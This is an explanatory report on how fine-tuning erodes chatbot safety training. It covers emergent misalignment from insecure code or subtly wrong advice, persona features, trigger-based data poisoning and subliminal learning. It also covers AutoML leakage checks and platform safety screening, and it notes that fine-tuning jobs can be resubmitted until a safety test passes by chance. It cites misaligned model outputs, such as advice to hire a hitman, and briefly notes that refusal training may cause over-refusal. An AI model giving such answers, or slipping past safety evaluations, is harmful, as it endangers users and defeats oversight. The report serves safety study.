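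Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give every training example a risk score. They first make two reference copies of the model, one trained on harmful answers and one given extra safety training. The difference between the original weights and those of the harmful copy defines a "danger direction", and the difference from the safer copy defines a safety direction. They then calculate how a single training step on one example, *z*, would change the weights:

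risk(*z*) = Σₘ [⟨*u*ₘ(*z*), *d*ₘ⟩ − ⟨*u*ₘ(*z*), *s*ₘ⟩]

Here *m* runs over the parts of the model that training changes. *u*ₘ(*z*) is the change the example would cause in part *m*, scaled to a length of one so that short answers don't get inflated scores. *d*ₘ and *s*ₘ are the danger and safety directions, and the angle brackets measure how far the change points along each one. An example gets a high score if it moves the weights more towards the harmful copy than towards the safer one.

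The method grew out of an experiment in which the team trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights drifted steadily in the danger direction, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the drift was fastest. The score then dropped below 1, although the drift had slowed. A safety check early in training could therefore give false reassurance. Cao and colleagues saw a similar delay. After 200 examples, the internal change before the answer was nearly complete in the typical weakened model, but compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

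These explanations can all be partly true. The first-words explanation concerns where refusals fail, while safety offset learning and internal resemblance concern which training examples make them fail. A builder still can't use any of them to predict how fine-tuning on a set of 500 letters will affect a chatbot.

### Judges, test requests and old models

All the large studies use automated judges, which can label meaningless replies as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. Afterwards, the model often answered harmful requests with single letters too. The automated judge, Llama Guard, labelled many of these replies unsafe, and the measured harmfulness rate rose from 27 to 49 percent. The model had become useless for conversation, but single-letter replies do not show that it was willing to help with a crime.

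This problem probably doesn't explain the main results. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst score, which a stray letter is unlikely to get. Cao and colleagues gave their judges a separate label for incoherent answers, and two judges from different companies agreed on 98.7 percent of the answers from LoRA models. Both judges could still be wrong, and no human checked their labels, but more than half of the labels would have to be wrong to turn a real rate of 1 percent into 59 percent.

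The rates overstate how much usable help the models gave. Cao and colleagues cut each answer off after 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and counted partial help as compliance. One of their harmful requests was for tools that collect email addresses from websites, which is much less serious than a request for malware.

The choice of test prompts matters most when the change in safety is small. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one collection of harmful prompts and less safe on another. A two-point change on a single collection is therefore weak evidence that a model has become safer or less safe, but a jump of 30 or 50 points is hard to attribute to the choice of prompts.

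Qi and colleagues tested models that are now obsolete, but the 2026 experiments found the same problem in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which are also less capable than the best models of late 2026. The largest model that Cao and colleagues tested has 32 billion weights, and their main results exclude models that reason before answering. When they trained one reasoning model on general instructions, it almost stopped reasoning, so they could not fairly compare its refusals before and after training. The evidence is strongest for small and medium-sized open models, which are also the easiest for individuals to fine-tune.

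### Why a task test misses the loss

Qi and colleagues give the example of someone who fine-tunes a chatbot to tutor high school students. The builder trusts the original model's safety training and takes no further precautions. If fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, the tutor may give students harmful answers unrelated to their lessons.

The builder would naturally test the tutor on schoolwork, and it would probably do well. Maths training improved the maths scores of all four models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested. It also caused the unexpected loss in OLMo-2-13B, which maths questions could not have revealed because they don't test how a model responds to a request for malware.

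Testing the tutor on real student messages would help only a little if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and the model complies with a quarter of such requests. A random sample of 200 messages would have an 82 percent chance of containing no harmful requests, and the chance that the model gives a harmful answer during the test would be only 5 percent. If a school's students send the tutor 10,000 messages a month, the model would still give an average of two or three harmful answers a month.

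The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, because these experiments did not measure how often students make harmful requests. Researchers chose the data, ran the training and wrote or collected the requests themselves. They also did not measure how much harm the answers do or how many builders would notice the problem. A builder can still run a basic check without those figures. If a model complies with a quarter of harmful requests, a builder who tries ten varied ones has about a 94 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

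## Flawed training data that changes a chatbot's general behaviour

Testing a fine-tuned chatbot with ten harmful requests can show that it has stopped refusing them, but could miss another fault that fine-tuning can cause. A chatbot trained on harmful or wrong answers in one narrow subject may start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, even to innocent questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

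Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that its behaviour also became misaligned outside coding. They first reported the result in February 2025 and published a fuller account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in *Nature* in January 2026. Their dataset had 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. In one example, the code copies a file and then gives every user of the computer permission to change it.

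The researchers then asked the trained model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. The researchers left out incoherent answers and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original never did. When a user wrote that she was fed up with her husband, the trained model suggested hiring a hitman.

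The rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1, a newer model. It was very low for GPT-3.5 and almost zero for GPT-4o-mini, according to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. "Emergent" refers to this pattern of a behaviour appearing mainly in larger models.

In a control experiment, the code stayed the same but the users explicitly asked for insecure code, for reasons such as teaching. Models trained on this data did not become similarly misaligned, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. Slipping a security flaw into a stranger's program may be malicious, but supplying one for a lesson is helpful.

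The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a builder also needs to test with ordinary questions. The models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 20 percent of the time on average, so asking each question once would have at least an 83 percent chance of producing one. But the researchers picked questions that were likely to draw out such answers, such as how the model would rule the world, which a clinic's patients would rarely ask.

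### Wrong advice

Few clinics would train a chatbot on insecure code, but some might train one on bad advice. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

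Training GPT-4o on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, whatever subject the answers covered, while training it on correct answers did not. The wrong answers also had a stronger effect than insecure code. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and builders are less likely to notice the subtle errors.

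Open models have the same problem. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four of them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. Between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 percent after training on good answers from the same fields. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found a rate of about 45 percent for OLMo 3, a small open model, after training on wrong career advice. These rates come from different questions and judges, so they don't show which subject is most dangerous.

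### How many bad examples it takes

A few hundred examples are enough to cause misalignment if all of them are bad. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on a random 5 percent of their bad career advice (about 295 examples) and got roughly as much misalignment as with the full set. Training on 1 percent (59 examples) had little effect. A clinic's 500 letters could therefore cause the problem if all of them were bad, but most are presumably fine.

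The evidence on mixed data is less consistent. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 percent of the programming data. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also trained GPT-4o on mixtures. Their charts show a noticeable effect in health, finance and law only when more than 75 percent of the answers were wrong, and none in programming. But they write in their discussion that dangerous answers became ten times as common with 10 to 25 percent wrong data, so the paper is weak evidence for any threshold.

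Mixing in ordinary conversations doesn't reliably prevent the effect either. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Five showed negligible misalignment, but the sixth gave misaligned answers 18 percent of the time. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the same proportions using bad medical advice, and the rate was 28.5 percent. The different models or training settings could explain the gap.

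Epifano then compared two ways of cleaning the data before training: deleting some of the wrong medical answers, or replacing them with correct answers to the same questions.

| Change to the training data | Wrong answers as a share of all examples | Misaligned answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| A quarter of the wrong answers deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| A quarter of the wrong answers corrected | 37.5% | 19.5% |
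| Half of the wrong answers deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Half of the wrong answers corrected | 25% | 14.1% |

The dataset with 33 percent wrong answers did more damage than the one with 37.5 percent, so the share of wrong answers can't be all that matters. The 37.5 percent dataset also contained correct medical answers, which seem to have counteracted some of the wrong ones. A builder who finds bad replies in a dataset should therefore correct them rather than delete them, if possible. Correcting replies also worked better than deleting them on Gemma 4 12B, an open model from 2026, and on financial advice.

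Multiple-choice medical tests would not have revealed the damage. All of Epifano's trained models scored within one point of the original model on these tests, but the quality scores for their written answers varied by more than 50 points out of 100.

A smaller share of bad data might still do some harm. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that adding 1 percent of misaligned examples to an ordinary training set was enough to make a model more dishonest. The rates above don't measure dishonesty, so this doesn't show that 1 percent would make a clinic's chatbot recommend hiring a hitman.

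### The persona explanation

Language models learn from text by and about all kinds of people, including liars and villains. Wang and colleagues think that training on wrong answers strengthens an internal pattern linked to such characters. They call this pattern a persona. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes those answers more probable, and a shift towards a villain's way of speaking does this for thousands of them at once. Villains' bad behaviour isn't limited to medicine or car repair, so the shift also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

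To look for such a pattern, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a program that separated the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They found the features that had become more active after training on bad data, then strengthened or weakened them while the model was writing. The feature with the greatest effect, which the team named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. This is good evidence that the feature helps to cause the behaviour.

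Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on bad data had made at most 35 percent misaligned. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features selected as likely causes worked, and the features that changed most in training did not have the strongest effects.

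Flawed training data probably changes a chatbot's general behaviour through more than one mechanism. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that bad training data also weaken some of the model's internal features linked to being a helpful assistant, and that reactivating these can make a misaligned model behave well again.

### Repair with good data

If bad data mainly strengthen a persona that the model already had, a little good data might weaken it. Wang and colleagues tested this on the GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code. After further training on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. After a similarly short round of training on correct health advice, 0.5 percent were misaligned.

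The repair may not remove everything the model learned. The version repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, even though both behaved well on general questions. Epifano also cites work by Dubiński and colleagues showing that harmless data can remove the misalignment on the usual test questions but leave it on questions that resemble the original bad data. The clinic's chatbot could therefore pass a general test but still behave badly when patients ask about medicines.

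Epifano's own repair used 1,712 corrected medical answers and cut the rate from 28.5 to 2.4 percent. The same number of ordinary chat examples cut it only to 14.9 percent. Correct answers to different medical questions worked as well as corrected answers to the original questions, so a builder could repair a model without finding every bad example. But the repaired models' medical answers still scored at least 10 points below the original model's.

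Adding good data can occasionally make a model behave worse. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on examples of cheating on programming tasks, all of which included an unusual instruction. The model gave misaligned answers about 7 percent of the time, roughly the same as before training. When the researchers added clean examples without the instruction, the rate rose to 16 percent, but only when the instruction was present. The contrast apparently taught the model to link the instruction to bad behaviour. Something similar might happen if all the bad replies in a clinic's training data came from one template, though the researchers built their datasets to produce the effect.

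### What an honest builder is likely to upload

Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers generated by a language model. A clinic's staff would have written its past replies, and the errors in them would probably be few and unintended.

Errors of that kind seem much less dangerous. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed human writing, including poor answers to maths questions and insecure code from real projects. Once they excluded models that often wrote incoherently, under 1 percent of the answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona was barely active. Excluding those models makes the result look slightly better than it is. One excluded model, trained on harmless Python code, gave misaligned answers 2 percent of the time and incoherent ones 8 percent of the time. A busy clinic could overlook this, though errors in the data weren't the cause.

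Vetter and colleagues found that training models on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Both the format and the wording differed, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. Neither study focused on dangerous advice that people had written in good faith, such as a supplement seller's emails telling customers to stop taking prescribed drugs. An honest builder may be most likely to run into the problem through a dataset full of such emails.

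Builders who let a language model write their training data have less reason to feel safe. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports that another language model checked 40 answers from one such dataset and found clear factual errors in 11, or errors in 16 by a looser count. Nobody confirmed these findings. The stricter count gives an error rate of 28 percent, above the 25 percent at which wrong health answers affected GPT-4o, but the errors here included things like a made-up score cutoff. Nobody knows whether accidental mistakes of this kind change a model's general behaviour, though they would more obviously teach it to repeat the mistakes.

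The 2026 experiments show that the effect persists in recent open models with up to 27 billion weights. They don't show how strong it is in the most capable models of late 2026. Larger models have usually been more vulnerable, which is some reason for concern.

Evidence from real businesses is harder to find. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry called *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), but it describes OpenAI's laboratory study, not harm to a customer. Real cases could also go unrecognised, because a shop owner who saw one vile reply would probably treat it as an ordinary chatbot error and would have little reason to suspect the product advice in the training data.

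Builders who train a model on another model's outputs can't rule out every problem by checking the data, because the new model can pick up traits that the outputs never mention. This is called subliminal learning. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that the inherited traits have ranged from a liking for owls to violent tendencies.

Betley and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on about 15,000 of the sequences. The trained model was misaligned, especially when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The sequences often included numbers with grim associations, such as 666 and 911, so an attentive reader might have noticed a problem. Subliminal learning may leave no such signs in the data, so a clinic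 that has another chatbot draft its example replies should choose one whose behaviour it would accept in its own chatbot.

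## What hosted platforms check before and after training

Companies that host training can check a builder's data before training starts and test the model before anyone uses it. These checks could protect people who trust a good score and don't know what else to look for. As of late 2026, however, platforms differ widely in what they check, and some of the most useful checks run only if the user asks for them.

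### AutoML checks and their defaults

The table compares four AutoML platforms. SageMaker Canvas is the no-code tool of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

| Platform | What happens by default | What the user must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Random split into training, validation and test data | Look for leaking columns, keep each patient's rows together, choose a split by date |
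| Microsoft Azure | Checks for rare outcomes, missing values and columns with too many different values | Look for leaking columns, switch on cross-validation |
| SageMaker Canvas | Checks for faults that could stop the build | Request the report that looks for leaks and duplicate rows |
| DataRobot | Removes columns that almost give away the answer and marks weaker suspects | Investigate the marked columns |

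Canvas warns the user if the column to be predicted has missing values or if a column name contains a double underscore, according to AWS's *Data validation*. Either fault could make the build fail. A build with a leaking column succeeds and the model gets an excellent score, but none of the listed checks looks for such a column.

AWS does offer a leakage check in Data Wrangler, the part of Canvas for preparing data. AWS's *Get Insights On Data and Data Quality* explains that the user has to request a report and can choose to name the column to be predicted. If the user does, the software fits a small model to each of the other columns alone and scores how well it predicts the answer, from 0 to 1. A score of 1 often means leakage. In one AWS example, the report flagged a suspected leak and found that 5.65 percent of the rows were duplicates. Such a report could alert the clinic to the leak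 from its fee column, but a manager who has never heard of leakage has little reason to request one.

Azure's automatic checks could give her false confidence. Microsoft's *Evaluate and compare models* lists three checks for models that sort cases into groups, and each can return "Passed". None of them tests for leakage, so a dataset containing the fee column could pass all three.

The check for rare outcomes is more useful to the clinic. Microsoft counts data as imbalanced when the smaller group is at most 20 percent of the size of the larger one. If patients miss 6.9 percent of appointments, the missed group is about 7 percent of the size of the kept group, so the data qualifies. The software then tests on a sample of the data whether giving missed appointments more weight helps, and keeps the change if it does. The manager doesn't have to understand any of this. As with EasyClassifier's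 nested cross-validation, the software can apply the remedy without information about what the columns mean.

### How much of a leak a detector finds

DataRobot has the strongest default of the four. According to its *Data quality checks*, the software scores each column by how well it predicts the answer, using the normalised Gini. The software removes columns that score above 0.975 and puts a yellow warning on those above 0.85.

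For a yes-or-no outcome, the normalised Gini is usually twice the area under the curve, minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Suppose the clinic recorded a fee for a share *f* of missed appointments and no kept ones. A random missed appointment then has a fee, and so ranks above a random kept one, with probability *f*. Otherwise the two tie, which counts as half. The area under the curve is therefore *f* + (1 − *f*)/2, and the Gini is *f*.

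| Missed appointments with a fee | Gini score | DataRobot's default response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.00 | Removes the column |
| 95% | 0.95 | Yellow warning |
| 80% | 0.80 | None |

If a receptionist waived one fee in five, the software would therefore not detect the leak. The model would still do very well in testing, because the fee alone identifies 80 percent of missed appointments with no false alarms. But it would fail in use, because no future appointment has a fee yet. Patients missed only about 1.5 percent of past appointments with no fee, so the model would rate nearly all future appointments as unlikely to be missed.

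Lower thresholds would catch more leaks but would also flag legitimate columns in subjects where one measurement predicts the outcome well. Thresholds that depend on the subject would work better. For example, the best model in the study of 1.1 million appointments had an area under the curve of 0.852, which is a Gini of about 0.70. Any single column in a clinic's data with a higher Gini than that deserves suspicion, but DataRobot's software wouldn't flag it until its Gini reached 0.85.

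The automatic removal also doesn't apply if the manager draws up her own list of columns. DataRobot then trains on every column she lists, including any that leak, so she would have to notice the warning and act on it. Nobody seems to have measured how often AutoML users do this. The closest evidence is from Starkova and Howley's study, in which four of 16 novices tended to skip the tool's assumptions about their columns.

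Checks on single columns also can't detect a test set that overlaps with the training data. DataRobot's *Running Code and Failing Models* (2021) describes a robotics benchmark in which 4,445 of the 4,449 test examples were also in the training data. More than a hundred papers had used the benchmark. One of the company's data scientists found the overlap after DataRobot's software showed a suspiciously large gap between two scores. DataRobot presents this as a success for its safeguards. The display clearly helped, but the data scientist also knew what such a gap could mean, whereas a beginner might have just reported the better score.

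H2O.ai's Driverless AI, another AutoML product, compares whole datasets as well as columns. *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI* explains that the software trains a model to guess which dataset a row came from. If the model guesses well, the datasets differ. This could show the clinic that its latest appointments no longer resemble the old ones, but only if the manager had chosen to split the data by date.

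AWS's *Autopilot data exploration report* acknowledges that software can't fix some problems without knowledge of the subject, which the clinic manager has. For each influential column, a tool could prompt her to say whether the clinic knows the value before the visit. This check would work whether the receptionist waived one fee in five or none.

### Default splits

Google's random split can leave few or no examples of a rare outcome in the test data. Google Cloud says it does not use stratified sampling, which would keep the share of each outcome the same in every set. Suppose a clinic uploads the minimum 1,000 rows to predict emergencies, and only ten are emergencies. There is about a 35 percent chance that none of the ten ends up in the 100 test rows, in which case training fails.

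Users can see when a run fails, but a completed run can still report an unreliable detection rate. There is a 58 percent chance that the test data contain only one or two emergencies, in which case the detection rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Training again on the same data wouldn't help, because Google's software would split it the same way. Google Cloud advises having at least 100 rows of each outcome, which would put about ten of each in the test data.

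To keep each patient's rows together, the manager must add a column that assigns every row to a set. She can easily do this in a spreadsheet once she knows why it matters. For images, Google Cloud's *About data splits for AutoML models* calls the random split the easiest option and says it "works well in most cases". It doesn't warn that a random split can put photographs of the same patient in different sets, a problem that could have affected the glaucoma classifier.

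Canvas builds up to 250 models and picks the best, according to AWS's *How custom models work*. AWS describes splitting the data into two parts, one for building the model and one for measuring its accuracy. If Canvas uses the same rows to pick the best model and to report its accuracy, selection bias will tend to make the reported accuracy too high. With 200 such rows, evenly divided between two outcomes, the best of 250 independent models with no predictive ability would average about 10 percentage points above chance. The bias would be smaller among real candidates, but still a concern for a clinic with little data.

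### Monitoring a model in use

Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) reports that AWS closed SageMaker Model Monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026. Model Monitor is AWS's drift monitor, which detects changes in a live model's data. AWS's *Clarify availability change* confirms that Clarify, its bias checker, closed to new customers the same day. Existing customers can keep using both tools, and Canvas was not affected.

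AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends seven open-source replacements for Model Monitor. Users set these up with notebooks, scripts or other developer tools, so a person who chose Canvas to avoid code would probably need to hire someone to do it. Two of the replacements come ready to run on the bank marketing data that Google and Microsoft use in their tutorials.

Even a working monitor might miss the clinic's problems. One of the replacements compares each column's recent values with the training data and, by default, sends an alert when more than 30 percent of the columns have changed. When the clinic starts sending text reminders, the rate at which forgetful patients turn up changes, but no input column shows that, and patients' ages and booking dates stay much the same. The fee column could register as a change because it is always blank for future appointments,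 but one changed column in ten is too few for an alert.

Comparing predictions with what happened is a better test. AWS's replacement for live models does this and by default sends an alert if accuracy falls below 80 percent, the area under the curve below 0.75 or the F1 score below 0.70. A model that never predicts a missed visit would pass the accuracy threshold, at 93 percent, but its F1 score of zero would trigger an alert. A decent model would trigger one too. If a model caught half the missed visits and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the others, about 35 percent of its flags would be right and its F1 score would be 0.41. The manager would get alerts from the first day and soon learn to ignore them. The thresholds are starting points for developers to change, but choosing better ones takes knowledge that a non-expert lacks.

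The clinic could instead compare each month's predictions with attendance in a spreadsheet. It would need to leave a few flagged patients without a reminder call. Otherwise, patients who came because of the call would count as false alarms, and the model would look less accurate the more the calls helped.

### Who can still fine-tune on a hosted service

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on July 2 it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The rest lose access in January 2027. OpenAI also scheduled Evals, its platform for testing models, to close on November 30, 2026, so builders with a fine-tuned OpenAI model will need another tool to test it.

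OpenAI's stated reason, in an email to developers quoted by the software company Tessl, was that newer models follow instructions much better and that writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. It didn't cite safety, but using prompts instead could still make chatbots safer because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. A clinic that describes its letter style in a prompt keeps the model's original safety training.

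Microsoft has kept some older OpenAI models trainable for longer, but a Microsoft employee said the extension was for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). A clinic starting from scratch in late 2026 may therefore find the best-known hosted options closed. Open models that it trains on its own computer come with no platform checks.

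### Screening the training data

Microsoft checks fine-tuning jobs for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 twice, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training, software screens the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories and isn't charged. Customers can't change the thresholds.

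Screening training data can stop someone from training a chatbot on violent or hateful replies. It can't stop a chatbot from refusing fewer harmful requests after training on harmless data, such as the Alpaca dataset or a clinic's polite letters, because that data contains nothing to flag. Screening would probably also miss the bad advice that makes chatbots misbehave more broadly, such as an email telling a customer to replace her heart pills with a supplement, because the advice is dangerous but not violent, sexual or hateful.

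How well screening detects openly harmful data depends on the software. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested three moderation tools on 100 openly harmful requests and the harmful answers to them. The tools flagged 4 to 17 percent of the requests and 17 to 27 percent of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score. The low detection rates were therefore due to the tools of the time, and current ones may be much better.

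Stricter screening brings more false alarms. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a job that Azure rejected for violent content, though the organisation needed those examples to train a classifier. The organisation had permission to change the filters on its deployed models, but this did not help with the screening of its training data. In another complaint, *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, a customer whose data included film and television scenes removed everything that a separate moderation check had flagged. Azure still rejected the data and did not say which rows caused the rejection.

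Two complaints can't show how common such rejections are, but the problem is easy to foresee in healthcare. A clinic's best replies to patients with suicidal thoughts could trigger the self-harm check. Deleting those replies would get the training job accepted, but the chatbot would then have no examples of how the clinic answers these patients.

Screening also requires a company to inspect the customer's data, which Qi and colleagues warn raises privacy and intellectual property concerns. Microsoft says it runs the checks in a private workspace in the same region as the customer's service and doesn't store training data for this purpose. For a clinic, the larger decision is whether to upload patients' letters at all, because once they are on the company's computers, an automated check that keeps no copy adds little exposure.

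### Testing the finished model

Microsoft's second check suits benign fine-tuning better because it tests the model's behavior. After training, software holds simulated conversations with the model and counts harmful answers. If there are too many, the customer can't deploy the model. This could catch a chatbot that stopped refusing harmful requests even though all its training data was harmless.

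But the test covers the same four categories as the screening. These leave out malware, fraud and the other subjects in which Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety most consistently. A clinic's chatbot that helps users forge prescriptions after fine-tuning could therefore pass. The test is still likely to catch the worst cases, because a model that has generally stopped refusing harmful requests would probably also do worse on violence and self-harm.

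If a model fails, Microsoft tells the customer to review the training data and submit the job again. That is sensible when the data contain something harmful, but if the model failed after fine-tuning on benign data, the clinic could read all 500 letters and find nothing to correct. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, which is good for privacy, but it means the customer learns which categories were a problem and has no record of the answers that failed.

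Resubmitting the same data might eventually succeed by luck, because Cao and colleagues found that identical data can produce models that differ widely in safety. If each run of a fine-tuning job has a 20 percent chance of producing a model that passes the safety test, a customer who runs it five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one pass. The model that passes may be safer, or it may have been tested on an easy set of conversations. This is selection bias again, and a new test of the chosen model would reduce it.

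OpenAI tests fine-tuned models too, and its customers have also had false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reports that a model for planning data analysis failed OpenAI's safety test. The developer then retrained on an older dataset that had passed, using the same settings and random seed, and the new model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again, which suggests that the test was at fault.

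After deployment, a filter can catch harmful answers that the earlier tests missed. By default, Microsoft filters both the user's messages and the model's answers. These filters are separate from the model, so fine-tuning can't weaken them. But the default filters also mainly target hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, along with copyright problems and attempts to manipulate the model. Customers can also change the filter settings.

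### Training with refusals

A platform could also try to keep fine-tuning from making a model less safe. The simplest way is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's data, so that the model learns to refuse as well as to write the customer's answers. Qi and colleagues tried this when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset.

| Safety examples added | Harmfulness rate after training |
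| --- | --- |
| None | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

The original model's rate was 5.5 percent, so the added refusals prevented between 37 and 46 percent of the increase. With 330 test requests, a rate near 20 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. The differences between the results for 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples could easily be due to chance, but the improvement over using none is too large to be.

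The reason more examples didn't help is less clear. Qi and colleagues point out that the original safety training also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from ratings of its answers, and that a set of sample refusals may not replace it. Alpaca also has tens of thousands of examples, so even 1,000 refusals were a small part of the training. When the researchers added 100 refusals to 100 openly harmful examples, the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, a much bigger drop than with Alpaca but to about the same level.

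The experiment did not measure how much the refusals reduced the model's usefulness. A chatbot that learns to refuse more might also refuse to tell a patient how many painkillers are too many. The same doubt applies to Guo and colleagues' repair with ten safety examples. Before using such examples, a platform would need to test the model on both harmful questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

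A platform could also make LoRA its default. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, models trained with LoRA kept their refusals much better than models that had all their weights trained, and they lost less general knowledge. However, Llama lost much of that protection for refusals as the training data grew.

In the same team's tests, leaving out the riskiest training examples prevented only part of the loss. Using the risk scores that Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed also requires training two reference copies of the model first. A hosting company could train those copies once and use them for every customer, but a clinic could hardly be expected to train them.

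Hosted services are well placed to apply these defences because they control the training. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, the only setting they could change was the number of passes through the data. They suggest that hosted services could add safety examples to every job, and developers of open training software could do the same by default. The clinic manager would then get these examples without having to know that her letters could weaken the model's refusals.

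## Open models: whether easier fine-tuning erodes safety training

A clinic that fine-tunes an open model on its own computer gets none of the checks that hosted platforms run. No-code tools have made this easy, so it's possible to argue that they make AI less safe overall. The argument goes like this:

1. Fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's safety training.
2. No-code tools reduce the skill and money that fine-tuning takes.
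3. People therefore make more models with weakened safety training.
4. They put these models into use without testing them for harmful answers.
5. More people therefore come to harm.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Every model that Cao and colleagues trained on general instructions complied with more harmful requests afterwards. The evidence for the rest of the argument is much weaker. The argument is also about accidental loss of safety training, so evidence about people who remove it on purpose is only slightly relevant to a clinic manager who wants a chatbot that writes polite letters.

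### What it takes to fine-tune an open model

Unsloth launched its Studio in March 2026 and now also offers it as a desktop app for Windows, Mac and Linux. The manager would load a model, import her letters and start training with the recommended settings. On Google's free Colab service, she could train most models with up to 22 billion weights. Jetson AI Lab's *Optimize Models with Unsloth* explains how to fine-tune a model with 4 billion weights on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board for robots and hobby projects.

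Training would also be quick. One pass through 500 letters in batches of eight takes 63 steps. If each step takes several seconds, a reasonable guess for a small model, the manager would wait about ten minutes.

Unsloth's recommended workflow has no step for testing safety. The screen shows the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example replies and can fall whether or not the model still refuses harmful requests. A safety test would fit easily into the final comparison with the original model. The app could send both models a fixed set of harmful requests and show how many each refused.

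People can also fine-tune a model by asking an AI agent to do it. Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing open models, describes this in *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025). Anthropic's Claude chooses the hardware, runs the training job and publishes the finished model. It also chooses whether to train all the weights or use LoRA, and the user may never learn that there was a choice. This choice made a large difference to safety in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

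Hugging Face no longer maintains AutoTrain, its own no-code trainer, so the *AutoTrain documentation* now directs users to tools that require code.

Fine-tuning was already fairly easy for anyone willing to copy a script. Before Unsloth Studio existed, *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found 49,982 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned with LoRA or similar methods that need few computing resources. The non-experts interviewed in 2018 mostly preferred copying code to using a graphical tool. No-code tools therefore matter most for people like the clinic manager, who would never have opened a script.

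### Whether people make more weakened models

The number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn, 2026). Many are derivatives, or versions of an existing model. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000.

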